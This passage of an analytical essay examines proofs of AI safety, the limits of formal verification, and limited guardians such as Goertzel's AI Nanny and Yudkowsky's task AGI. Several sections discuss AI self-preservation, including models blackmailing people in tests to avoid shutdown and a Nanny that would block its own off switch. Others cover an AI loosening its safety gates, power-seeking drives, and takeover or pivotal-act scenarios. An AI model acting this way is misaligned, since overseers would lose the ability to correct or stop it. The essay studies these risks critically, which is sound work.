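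Scrivens also tried the gate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable parameters added. Here "safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its normal value. All 50 changes tested inside the limit were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. Scrivens estimated $L$ from samples and multiplied it by five as a margin, so at this size the guarantee depends on an estimate.

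### A cap on capacity

A self-improving AI can also damage its ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study changes that look like improvements on the available data but give the AI no information about new cases.

The VC dimension of a family of predictors measures its capacity. It is the largest number of examples to which the family can give every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. An AI might separate points on a line with a polynomial, and raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves the fit. Polynomials of degree $d$ have VC dimension $d+1$. With 20 examples, the AI can reach degree 19 and fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so a perfect score is no evidence that it will do well on the next example.

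Wang and colleagues consider all the predictors that an AI could reach by following its own rule for changing itself. They prove that the AI keeps a learning guarantee for every possible source of data if and only if these predictors together have a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because a family with a single predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but all such families combined can have an infinite one.

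They propose a rule with two gates. The new version must belong to a collection with a VC dimension of at most $K$, which the designers fix before they look at the validation data (examples they have kept aside for testing). Its error on those data must also fall by at least $2\varepsilon+\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement worth having and $\varepsilon$ allows for luck. For $n$ validation examples and a chance $\delta$ of being misled, $\varepsilon$ is roughly proportional to

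$$\sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

To halve this allowance, the designers need four times as much validation data. With high probability, every accepted change reduces the true error by at least $\tau$. That probability doesn't fall as the changes accumulate, because a single bound covers the whole collection. Yudkowsky wanted proof to provide assurance about an AI's goals that likewise wouldn't weaken as changes accumulated.

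The cap also limits how far the AI can improve. An AI that starts with an error of 30% can make at most 20 changes if the best predictor in the collection has an error of 10% and each change must cut the error by at least one percentage point. This rule would therefore fail Scrivens's second condition.

The guarantee has other limits. It assumes that new cases come from the same unchanging source as the old ones, and it concerns average error, which can be low even if the AI makes a rare, disastrous mistake. The AI must also leave the gates unchanged, although it may have a reason to loosen them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to them to preserve the cap, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the safeguards themselves. They also note that their bounds are for the worst case, and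 that large networks often generalize much better than such bounds predict.

### What a designer gives up

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that designers who want a safety guarantee have to give up generality, speed or exactness.

| Design | Sacrifice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The AI may make only changes of approved kinds | Generality | It can't make some useful and safe changes |
| The AI stops after each change until a checker approves a proof | Speed | It stands idle, and loses safe options whose proofs are too long |
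| The AI needs only a statistical certificate, say at 99.9% confidence | Exactness | Some unsafe versions get through |

Gatekeeper designs involve the second sacrifice. If the AI doesn't wait for the check, an unverified version runs until the check finishes. Under the third design, each certificate has a small chance of error, and these chances add up.

The best property to sacrifice depends on what the system is for. A battery controller needs little generality, so its designers can forbid almost every change to it. People would build an AGI partly to find new ideas, and a list of approved changes written in advance would exclude many of those ideas. Its designers could instead let it propose any change and wait for a proof each time, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, but they would give up speed.

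## Would a proof cover what matters in the real world?

A designer who accepts those sacrifices and gets a valid proof may still have proved the wrong thing. Critics of Friendly AI have raised this worry since at least 2010. Some add that such a proof would do harm, because people would trust the machine more than they should.

### Physics, values and the missing goal

In his 2010 essay, Goertzel complained that people who wanted a "provably" safe AGI rarely explained what they meant by "provably". His best guess was that they meant an AGI whose safety follows from mathematical arguments together with assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He wasn't sure whether that party was the great majority of scientists or the Singularity Institute.

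He doubted that such a proof would apply to the real world, partly because it would depend on current physics. A proof about computation describes an ideal mathematical machine, and engineers need physics to connect that machine to a real computer. Physicists have radically revised their theories before, and another such revision might make the proof irrelevant.

Steve Omohundro answered a similar doubt in 2024 by citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known physics covers everything in everyday life. Physicists have tested it at energies up to about $10^{11}$ electron volts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. Any future theory will have to match current predictions almost exactly in that range, so a revision to physics is unlikely to change how a chip behaves.

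Known physics that a model leaves out is a bigger problem. Programmers assume that a memory cell keeps its 0 or 1 until a program changes it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same cells repeatedly until bits in neighbouring cells flip, which can let an attacker steal cryptographic keys. The cause is an electrical effect that has grown worse as manufacturers have packed cells more closely. A proof that relied on the programmers' assumption would still be valid, but it would give no protection against the attack. Omohundro himself uses this example, and he would respond by modelling the electrical effect too.

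Goertzel's other objections concern what to prove. He wrote that human values are "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", and that people grasp them mainly through practice, empathy and remembered experience. He thought an AGI would learn them best by interacting with people, which is hard to combine with a guarantee. Even if someone proved that a certain kind of AGI always achieves a goal $G$, they would still have to express "friendliness" as $G$, and nobody knows how to do that.

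A law can use a vague word like "reasonable" and leave judges to interpret it later, but a proof needs values to be defined in advance. Values also change, and a stable goal preserves the mistakes of the people who wrote it. A goal written by educated Europeans in 1700 might well have permitted slavery, and an AI proven to keep that goal would have continued to permit it. Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate what people would want was partly meant to avoid this, but someone would still have to define the extrapolation. Goertzel considered that plan incredibly infeasible. He had suggested a variant, which he admitted was neither guaranteed to succeed nor neatly formalized.

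MIRI largely agreed about the difficulty. In 2013 Muehlhauser wrote that friendliness seemed much harder to specify than security, because it involves a lot of philosophy and people are notoriously bad at philosophy. Small chances of error also add up. If people care about 20 separate things, and designers have an independent 95% chance of capturing each one, they have a 36% chance of capturing all 20.

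Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has fundamental limits. It shows that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means no known method can do this checking quickly in every case. But even a fast checker wouldn't solve Goertzel's problem, because someone would still have to decide what it should check.

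### How "provably secure" systems fail

Cryptographers have offered mathematical guarantees since the 1970s, and Muehlhauser's post describes several that failed.

In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme with a proof of security. The user picks two large secret primes and publishes their product $n$. To encrypt a message $m$, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by $n$:

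$$c = m^2 \bmod n.$$

Rabin proved that anyone with an efficient way to decrypt such messages could also factor $n$, which cryptographers assume is impractical when $n$ is large enough. To see why, suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so $n = 77$.

1. Someone who wants to factor 77 picks a number, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.
2. They give 23 to the decryption method. Four numbers have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The method can't tell which of them they started with.
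3. If it returns 32, they calculate $32 - 10 = 22$. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes. If it returns 45, the same calculation gives 7.
4. If it returns 10 or 67, they learn nothing and try again with another number. Each attempt succeeds half the time, so ten attempts all fail only about once in a thousand.

Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, pointed out that an attacker might trick the user into decrypting a number the attacker had chosen. The user then serves as the decryption method. The attacker sends 23, gets back 32 and learns the secret primes. Rabin's proof was correct, but it didn't cover an attacker who could do this.

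In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of RSA by studying the error messages that came back after failed attempts. Other attackers measure the power a computer uses while it decrypts, or the radiation it gives off, and can sometimes work out its secrets by analyzing those measurements statistically. Security proofs usually leave out such physical leaks.

Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme called OMS, with a proof of its security. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. A four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had noticed.

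Mistakes in mathematics are usually less harmful than that. Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, collects many examples and concludes that most flawed proofs still have true conclusions. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal of reviews, reportedly thought that most new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers and could repair all but one. But mathematicians have good intuitions about which theorems are true, and nobody has comparable experience with superhuman AI.

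Even a low error rate matters when a proof promises a tiny risk. Suppose a proof puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the proof is wrong, and a 10% chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then

$$0.99 \times 10^{-9} + 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.001,$$

or one in a thousand, which is a million times the proven figure.

### A premise that turned out to be false

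Security proofs also assume that certain problems are hard. In October 2026, AI refuted one of the best-known assumptions of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi formulated in 1999.

ETH concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Given $n$ switches and a list of rules, each involving at most three switches, the task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes up to $2^n$ attempts. Under ETH, there is some fixed $\delta > 0$ such that every method needs at least about $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case.

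On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes a time that grows roughly like

$$e^{\,n/\sqrt{\log n}}.$$

For large enough $n$, this is less than $2^{\delta n}$, however small $\delta$ is, so ETH is false. The improvement is modest for puzzles of any practical size, because $\sqrt{\log n}$ is only about 3.7 even with a million switches. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

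Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers had assumed ETH, according to Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that the computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov said about 50 of his own papers might be affected. The article adds that the result does not directly break existing encryption.

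Many of these papers prove that some other problem has no fast algorithm if ETH is true. Those theorems are still true, and their proofs would still pass a computer check. But because ETH is false, they don't show how hard the other problem is. It may still be hard, but researchers have lost this reason for thinking so.

A safety certificate could fail in the same way. If it proves that an AI is safe under certain assumptions, a checker will keep accepting it even after someone refutes one of those assumptions. The people relying on it would have to notice the refutation and withdraw the certificate.

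An assumption can also be too optimistic without being completely wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme based on a problem about lattices (regular grids of points). The attack roughly halves the scheme's security in bits. For a scheme that was supposed to take $2^{128}$ steps to break, that would mean $2^{64}$ steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer. As *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out, nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack doesn't work on its better-known relative, Falcon. Cryptographers publish their schemes for others to attack before anyone relies on them, but the builders of a superhuman AI might not get such a trial period.

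In 2024, Omohundro recommended relying on as few unproven assumptions as possible and choosing standard ones that many researchers test. He noted that some forms of cryptography need no assumptions about hard problems, though they are less convenient. ETH was the kind of standard assumption he had in mind. Because so many researchers used it, hundreds of results lost their support at once, but the news also reached everyone concerned within days.

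### What a proof checker can catch

| What goes wrong | Example | Would a proof checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The proof contains an error | OMS | Yes |
| The definition of security leaves out an attack | Rivest's attack on Rabin's scheme | No |
| The model leaves out a physical effect | Rowhammer, power use | No |
| An assumption is false | ETH | No |
| The goal isn't what people want | A badly specified Friendly AI | No |

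A checker also verifies only the exact statement it is given. OpenAI had its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) checked in Lean, but the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. That bound still refutes ETH. For an AGI, though, a small difference between the statement people read and the one a computer checked could be important.

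Gwern quotes a story that the mathematician Richard Hamming told about the first atomic bomb test. A colleague asked Hamming to check a calculation of the chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The arithmetic seemed correct to Hamming, but he could not vouch for the formulas describing oxygen and nitrogen, because nobody could do experiments at those energies. The colleague replied that he wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics. Computers can now check arithmetic almost perfectly, but somebody still has to check whether the formulas describe the physics correctly.

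### Dickson's case against proofs about the world

In 2024 Andrew Dickson raised similar doubts about guaranteed safe AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and Omohundro replied at length in the comments.

Dickson mainly argues that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a tool called PropCheck to guarantee that software bugs would not make the lander fail. The guarantee did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail with perfect software.

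Omohundro replied that the world's five million or so bridges rarely collapse because engineers have precise design rules and know when their models apply. If someone writes these rules in Lean, a computer can confirm that an AI's bridge design follows them, so nobody has to trust the designer. Another commenter objected that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still bring it down.

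Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. This concession matters because he and Tegmark want proofs mainly as a defence against such adversaries. They would need better rules, and people would have to discover those rules before a computer could check them.

A stronger example for Omohundro's side is ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published proofs about part of it, and American aviation authorities have since adopted the system. So proofs can contribute to safety in the physical world. But these proofs assume that aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical faults, and the researchers used simulations to study many of the problems they found.

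Dickson also argues that the worst threats are too complicated to model, and that even with a model, nobody could collect enough data to use it. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A Google team that mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that level of detail, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

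Omohundro answered that a proof does not always need a simulation. One can show that a weight on a frictionless spring never moves beyond a certain distance by proving that its total energy stays constant, without tracing its path. This works because a spring obeys a simple law, but nobody knows a comparable law for what happens to a person infected with a new virus.

### A DNA synthesizer with a proof

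A DNA synthesizer takes a sequence of letters and makes the corresponding molecule. Someone who wants a proof that it never makes anything harmful could choose among several specifications.

| Specification | What the proof has to cover | What people still have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| The machine never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens | Comparing one text with another | The list |
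| It makes only sequences that an authority has digitally signed | Checking a signature | The authority's judgement |
| It never makes anything that could harm a person | The effects of every possible sequence on the human body | The definition of harm |

The proofs for the list and the signature need a world model that covers only the machine, its code and the signature scheme. A proof that nothing the machine makes could harm anyone would need a model of biology far beyond present science. That model would have to predict what a sequence does if it is the genome of a new virus, or if someone inserts it into a human cell, and the effects could differ from person to person.

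Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He likes formal verification, but he thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

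Omohundro accepts that AI can't yet tell whether an arbitrary sequence is dangerous, and proposes that today's synthesizers make only sequences that carry a responsible body's signature of approval. Checking for a signature would be a real improvement, but it would prove only that somebody had approved the sequence. One reader accused Dickson of attacking a much stronger proposal than anyone had made. That criticism is fair with respect to Dalrymple and colleagues, since their examples include synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens. But Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper also described designs that would be "provably safe for humans", so Dickson didn't invent the stronger version.

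A buyer also has to know that the physical synthesizer matches the one described in the proof. Dickson points out that it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. He concludes that any such proof would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Omohundro would use hardware that detects tampering, along with secure records of how each part was made and maintained. This would reduce the need for inspections, but someone would still have to check that the records were true when entered.

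Dickson granted that AI would help to find proofs, but doubted that it would help much with modelling the world before superintelligence arrived, when it would be too late. Omohundro cited experts who expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD, and it has now done much better than that. But making proofs easier to find doesn't make the world model any more accurate.

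When another commenter asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. The commenter replied that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge. His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before it exists is the most dangerous. His proofs would limit what an unfriendly AI could do without making it friendly.

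### Do guarantees make people careless?

MIRI replied to critics that proof is necessary but not sufficient. Muehlhauser presented proof as a source of extra confidence, more precise than any other method and useful alongside testing. Trying to prove something can also expose a hidden assumption, which is how MIRI found the Löbian obstacle.

This is a good reason to attempt proofs, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. Omohundro's five million bridges stand without machine-checked proofs. MIRI's claim that proofs are necessary depends mostly on the argument that small risks add up over many self-modifications.

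Some critics worry that a proof would give people false confidence. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of failing because of faults that a proof would rule out, and an independent 10% chance of failing because some assumption is false. Its total risk is 19%, and a proof reduces this to 10%. But if its builders then stop testing their assumptions, and the risk from false assumptions rises to 20%, the total risk is slightly higher than it was without the proof.

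It's unclear how often this happens. No safety engineering study seems to compare how carefully people test and monitor verified and unverified systems.

The closest evidence comes from theoretical computer science. In 2016 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi warned of a "moral hazard" in relying on unproven assumptions about hard problems. One of his examples was a paper proving that if SETH, a stronger version of ETH, is true, no method can compute edit distance much faster than the standard ones. Edit distance is the smallest number of small changes that turn one text into another.

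Piotr Indyk, who co-wrote the paper, defended it in *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* (2016), pointing out that the paper's title includes the words "unless SETH is false". The *Boston Globe* had reported the result under the headline "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution that Doesn't Exist", and mentioned the condition only at the end of the article. SETH was refuted along with ETH in October 2026, so the theorem no longer gives any reason to think that the solution doesn't exist.

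Experts seem to have handled the uncertainty fairly well here. Indyk thought SETH was probably true, but wrote that this opinion was far from universal. Ryan Williams of MIT had long publicly doubted ETH and said he felt vindicated, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Readers of the newspaper were much more likely to miss the condition.

Executives, officials and investors would take part in decisions about an AGI, and few of them would read the proof. The researchers who wrote it could follow Indyk's example and state their main assumptions wherever they state the guarantee, but they couldn't stop a company from leaving those assumptions out of its advertising.

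## Is a limited guardian easier to make safe than a Friendly AI?

Goertzel's AI Nanny was meant to give people up to 200 years to work out what a friendly superintelligence should be like. The plan makes sense only if a safe Nanny is much easier to build than the superintelligence, as he assumed in his fourth premise. But according to the Alignment Forum's entry on the Nanny, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute suggested in 2012 that programming a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI.

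Goertzel had already heard a stronger objection, that a Nanny would be harder to build than an AI that improves itself without limit and stays friendly. He found this wholly implausible. Keeping goals fixed through radical self-improvement raises hard philosophical and technical problems, he wrote, and engineers would then face further problems that nobody can foresee. He also saw an "almost surely irreducible uncertainty" in creating something massively more intelligent than oneself. A Nanny would stay only somewhat more intelligent than humans, so he regarded it as "merely" a very difficult, very large engineering project.

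### The seven goals

Giving up radical self-improvement makes some of the Nanny's goals easier to program safely, but not all of them.

| The Nanny's goal | What its builders have to solve | How much its limits help |
|---|---|---|
| Don't change your goals | Goal stability | A great deal |
| Don't rapidly change your intelligence | A definition of intelligence that also covers tools and helpers | Not at all, since a Friendly AI needs no such rule |
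| Hand over to a more intelligent AI | How to recognize a safe successor | They only postpone the problem |
| Help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity | How to describe these aims without harmful side effects | Somewhat |
| Prevent technologies that threaten your other goals | How to judge research, and when to stop protecting itself | Very little |
| Do nothing that a strong majority would oppose if they knew | A model of informed human preferences | Somewhat |
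| Stay open to the idea that you have misread your goals | Corrigibility | Very little |

The Nanny's clearest advantage is goal stability. Suppose it receives one upgrade a year for 200 years. The total risk to its goals stays at about 1% if each upgrade carries a risk of 1 in 20,000. An AI that makes a billion changes to itself would have to keep the risk per change to 1 in 100 billion to meet the same limit, so the Nanny's builders could tolerate an error rate per change five million times higher. People would also have time to examine each upgrade.

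But the Nanny would go on learning for 200 years, and the world its goals refer to would change. One goal mentions "a strong majority of humans". Goertzel hopes one day to make several copies of himself, some of which would merge with AIs. If people began doing this during the Nanny's term, it would have to decide how many humans each of them counted as, and a rule against editing its goals would not help with that.

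To respect that majority, the Nanny needs a model of what informed people would want. This model can be less ambitious than the one Yudkowsky's plan to extrapolate humanity's wishes needed, because the Nanny only has to predict whether people would object to a particular action. However, it would have to do so constantly. If it takes a million significant actions a day and wrongly predicts consent for one in a million, it will do something most people would oppose about once a day, or 73,000 times in 200 years.

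Researchers disagree about how much such mistakes matter. Yudkowsky and fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed a similar case in the comments on *Task-directed AGI*, Arbital's page about limited AI. Christiano argued that an AI that guesses its user's instructions will mostly make harmless mistakes, since even a crude model of people would not predict that the user wants to die. Yudkowsky expected a powerful AI's search for good plans to turn up something extreme that a person would approve by mistake.

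Suppose the Nanny compares a million plans for ending a disease. People would oppose 100,000 of them, but its model fails to flag one in a thousand of those, so 100 objectionable plans get through. If the harshest plans also end the disease fastest, the Nanny may well choose one of those 100. Christiano agreed that something might go wrong if an AI optimized its plans to get past such a test, and he thought such optimization should never happen. Goertzel's design seems to allow it, because the Nanny chooses whichever actions it calculates will best achieve its goals. The Nanny could also change what people object to, because its robots would include teachers, who would help form the opinions of each new generation.

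The goal of staying open-minded requires corrigibility, and Nayebi could prove corrigibility over many steps only for an agent that hardly plans ahead. Goertzel called this a tough problem without a perfect solution. He conceded that the Nanny might misread this goal too, and then misinterpret the others without being open to correction. The goal also covers only misreadings. If the programmers write a goal badly and the Nanny interprets it exactly as written, nothing on the list requires it to accept a correction, and it is strongly inhibited from changing its goals.

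A Friendly AI could improve itself freely, but the Nanny has to avoid becoming much more intelligent, even though more intelligence would help with almost everything else it has to do. In *Limited AGI* (2017), Yudkowsky wrote that designers would presumably have to block this incentive "all over the place". Even without changing its own code, a Nanny could buy more computers or build a set of specialized programs that together outthink it.

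### Goal drift and the pursuit of power

People asked Goertzel why the Nanny would not make itself a dictator. He answered that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no automatic inclination to change them. He wrote that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology, and that people are not built as rational, goal-oriented systems. Yudkowsky had argued much the same when he said he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder. But in his 2012 debate with Muehlhauser, Goertzel relied on the idea that a highly intelligent AGI would revise its goals as it learned about the world. If it would, the Nanny's builders would have to suppress this tendency for 200 years.

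Others cited Steve Omohundro's paper on "basic AI drives", which argues that AI systems will tend to seek resources and protect themselves because this helps with almost any goal. Goertzel called the paper an instant classic but thought its arguments were mainly evolutionary and applied to an AI that competes with others of roughly equal power. He thought the Nanny would have no such rivals unless somebody got past its defences or it met alien minds.

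But an AI can have a reason to protect itself even without a rival, if it expects people to switch it off, as the models did in Anthropic's blackmail tests. Goertzel's list also requires self-protection, because the Nanny must prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. A reliable off switch is one of those technologies, unless the builders make an exception for it.

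### Turchin's simpler guardians

Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, accepted that a superintelligent Nanny would bring back all the problems of controlling AI, and looked for a less intelligent guardian. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) describes four levels.

| Level | Guardian | Source of its ability |
|---|---|---|
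| 1 | A surveillance system that enforces a ban on self-improving AI | Wide coverage, with little intelligence |
| 2 | A large international AI project, or a human mind copied into a computer | Stored knowledge, or a human mind running very fast |
| 3 | "AI police", a network of narrow AIs | Many specialized programs |
| 4 | Goertzel's Nanny | General intelligence well above the human level |

Turchin worked out the third level in *Narrow AI Nanny*. He starts from the problem that people need powerful AI to stop others from building dangerous AI, but powerful AI is itself dangerous. He proposes using AI without general intelligence, which would get its power from huge amounts of data. As a precedent, he cites a machine that could do only one job, the one that helped the Allies break the German Enigma code in the Second World War.

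The secret service of a nuclear power, probably the United States or China, would use such AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other country. It would then take over the world, install surveillance everywhere, and either ban advanced AI or develop it slowly. Turchin does not recommend this. He writes that it would mean starting a war against the whole world, that the advantage might last no more than a year, and that corrupt officials might use the system for their own profit. He much prefers a peaceful United Nations committee, though he thinks it would also need AI police.

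A network of narrow programs has no goals of its own that could drift, so its safety depends on the goals of the people who run it. It would also be worse than the Nanny at finding dangerous projects. A program that doesn't understand research has to flag every project that scores above a threshold for suspicion. If 100 out of a million projects are dangerous, a high threshold might limit false alarms to 1,000 but miss 20 of the dangerous projects. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes this dilemma in political repression, where a low threshold harms innocent people and causes a backlash, and a high one leaves blind spots. China has gone through cycles of tightening and abrupt loosening.

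Turchin's plan also assumed that narrow AI would keep advancing while general AI lagged behind. General-purpose models have since improved so quickly that this opportunity has probably passed.

A human mind copied into a computer, or "upload", would at least be less alien than other AIs. Turchin and colleagues call an upload that serves as guardian an "AI king". If it ran 10,000 times faster than a brain, a 200-year reign would last two million years for the upload. Goertzel's remark about power would not apply to an upload, because it would have human psychology.

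A reader of a MIRI post worried that even the nicest person might accidentally wipe out everyone else if made superintelligent and left running for a long time. Another reader replied that such a mind would also be far better at assessing risks, and suggested uploading several people so that no single person's values would dominate. *First human upload as AI Nanny* concedes that uploading technology is lagging and suggests that a working model of a human mind, or a group of people equipped with narrow AI, is more plausible.

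### An AI that does one job

Yudkowsky's idea of a limited AI is a "task-directed AGI", which carries out orders that take limited effort. If someone asks it to paint a car pink, it paints one car and stops. It can ask its users questions before and during the job, and it needs only enough power for that job. Users who asked it to cure cancer would have to explain what that means, including that the patients should survive, but this might be simpler than describing everything people value.

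Arbital's page suggests that building a limited guardian instead of a Friendly AI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The Alignment Forum's *Task AGI* lists some of the problems that remain, such as keeping the AI's way of reasoning stable and identifying what its users intend. Both would also be problems for a Friendly AI. Even so, Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) reports that MIRI and related organizations had become more interested in funding research on limited systems.

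In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that an AI that decides for itself what is good in the long run is much harder to build than a cautious one that follows short-term orders. But he left some probability that almost all the difficulty lies in problems such as stability and "getting the AI to do anything you specify, at all". In that case, the Friendly AI would be only about 1% harder to build than the limited one.

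Goertzel's fourth premise depends mainly on which part of making an AI safe is hardest. If it is describing what is good, a guardian with a short list of goals is much easier to build than a Friendly AI. If it is getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal reliably, Muehlhauser and Salamon are right that the guardian is not much easier.

By 2022 Yudkowsky had moved closer to their view. He wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that practically all the difficulty is in building a powerful AI that is not certain to kill everyone. Once people can do that, he thought, slightly more effort would probably bring the risk below 5%. He was writing about an AI with a single engineering task, so he did not expect limiting an AI's job to remove the main difficulty. Present models offer some support for this view, since they can discuss human values in detail but, as Lindsey observed, training meant to align their behaviour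 often generalizes poorly.

A limited AI that does a single job would be enough only if that job ended the danger. Yudkowsky calls such a job a "pivotal act", which LessWrong's page on the term defines as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In one example, the AI copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, so each gets 10,000 years to work on alignment in one calendar year.

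The same page describes an AI that can only produce machine-checked proofs of theorems people chose in advance. It would be very safe, but nobody has found an obvious way to save the world by learning that a particular theorem is provable. AI has since proved many theorems, but this has not stopped companies from building more powerful AI.

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act is to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. People could make more, so the AI would have to keep destroying GPUs until the situation improved, as a commenter on *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* pointed out. *We should think about the pivotal act again* criticizes the idea for concentrating on hardware and neglecting people and power structures. An AI that guards against new chips for decades no longer has one limited job and is a Nanny with fewer goals.

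Milder acts might be safer, but Yudkowsky thinks they would not work. He imagined GPT-4 posting scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter, which he thought would be "cool" but would not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes and discusses his conclusion that "there are no pivotal weak acts".

### Who would control the guardian

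An obedient AI gives power to whoever is allowed to give it orders. Arbital's page calls this moral hazard the obvious disadvantage of a task-directed AI. The makers of an AI that acts on its own face the greatest temptation while they are building it, but the users of an obedient AI face temptation for as long as they use it. Goertzel's Nanny would not take orders from anyone unless its builders had added a secret override, so it would be harder to abuse but also harder to correct.

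In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked similar questions about gentler plans in which many institutions would cooperate to make the world safe. He asked what violence the planners would use against countries that refused to have their computers monitored, who would control the drones, and whether "this world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening any such plan is.

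The post argues that a laboratory intending to burn the world's GPUs would cause great fear. Turchin and colleagues warn that a rival country might even launch a nuclear strike to prevent the creation of an AI meant to stop all others.

The children in Goertzel's metaphor become independent when their nanny leaves, but his AI Nanny would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI. People would govern themselves again only if that AI let them. A state with AI police would have no built-in deadline, and its officials could use the system against anyone who asked for one. The Insider reports that language models will help the Chinese authorities to detect discontent in their enormous stores of data and suppress protests before people reach the streets.

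### Bostrom's vulnerable world

These drawbacks might still be acceptable if the alternative is bad enough. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks no government could have kept the secret for long, and that extortionists, nihilists and curious people would have destroyed many cities.

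His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, civilization will at some point become extremely likely to be devastated unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

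Goertzel made a similar point about small groups being able to do more and more damage. Bostrom adds a reason to doubt that changing people's attitudes would help much. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which comes to over 8,000 people worldwide. He thinks that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to cause devastation. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and the number needed could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Reducing the group to 5,000 would then prevent devastation in only

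$$\frac{\log_{10} 2}{4} \approx 7.5\%$$

of cases.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what effective prevention might look like. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI classifies what they are doing. Human officers review anything suspicious and can call the police. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of the world's output. His argument supports surveillance and stronger global government, but not necessarily an independent AI guardian, because people decide how to respond to the possible threats that AI detects.

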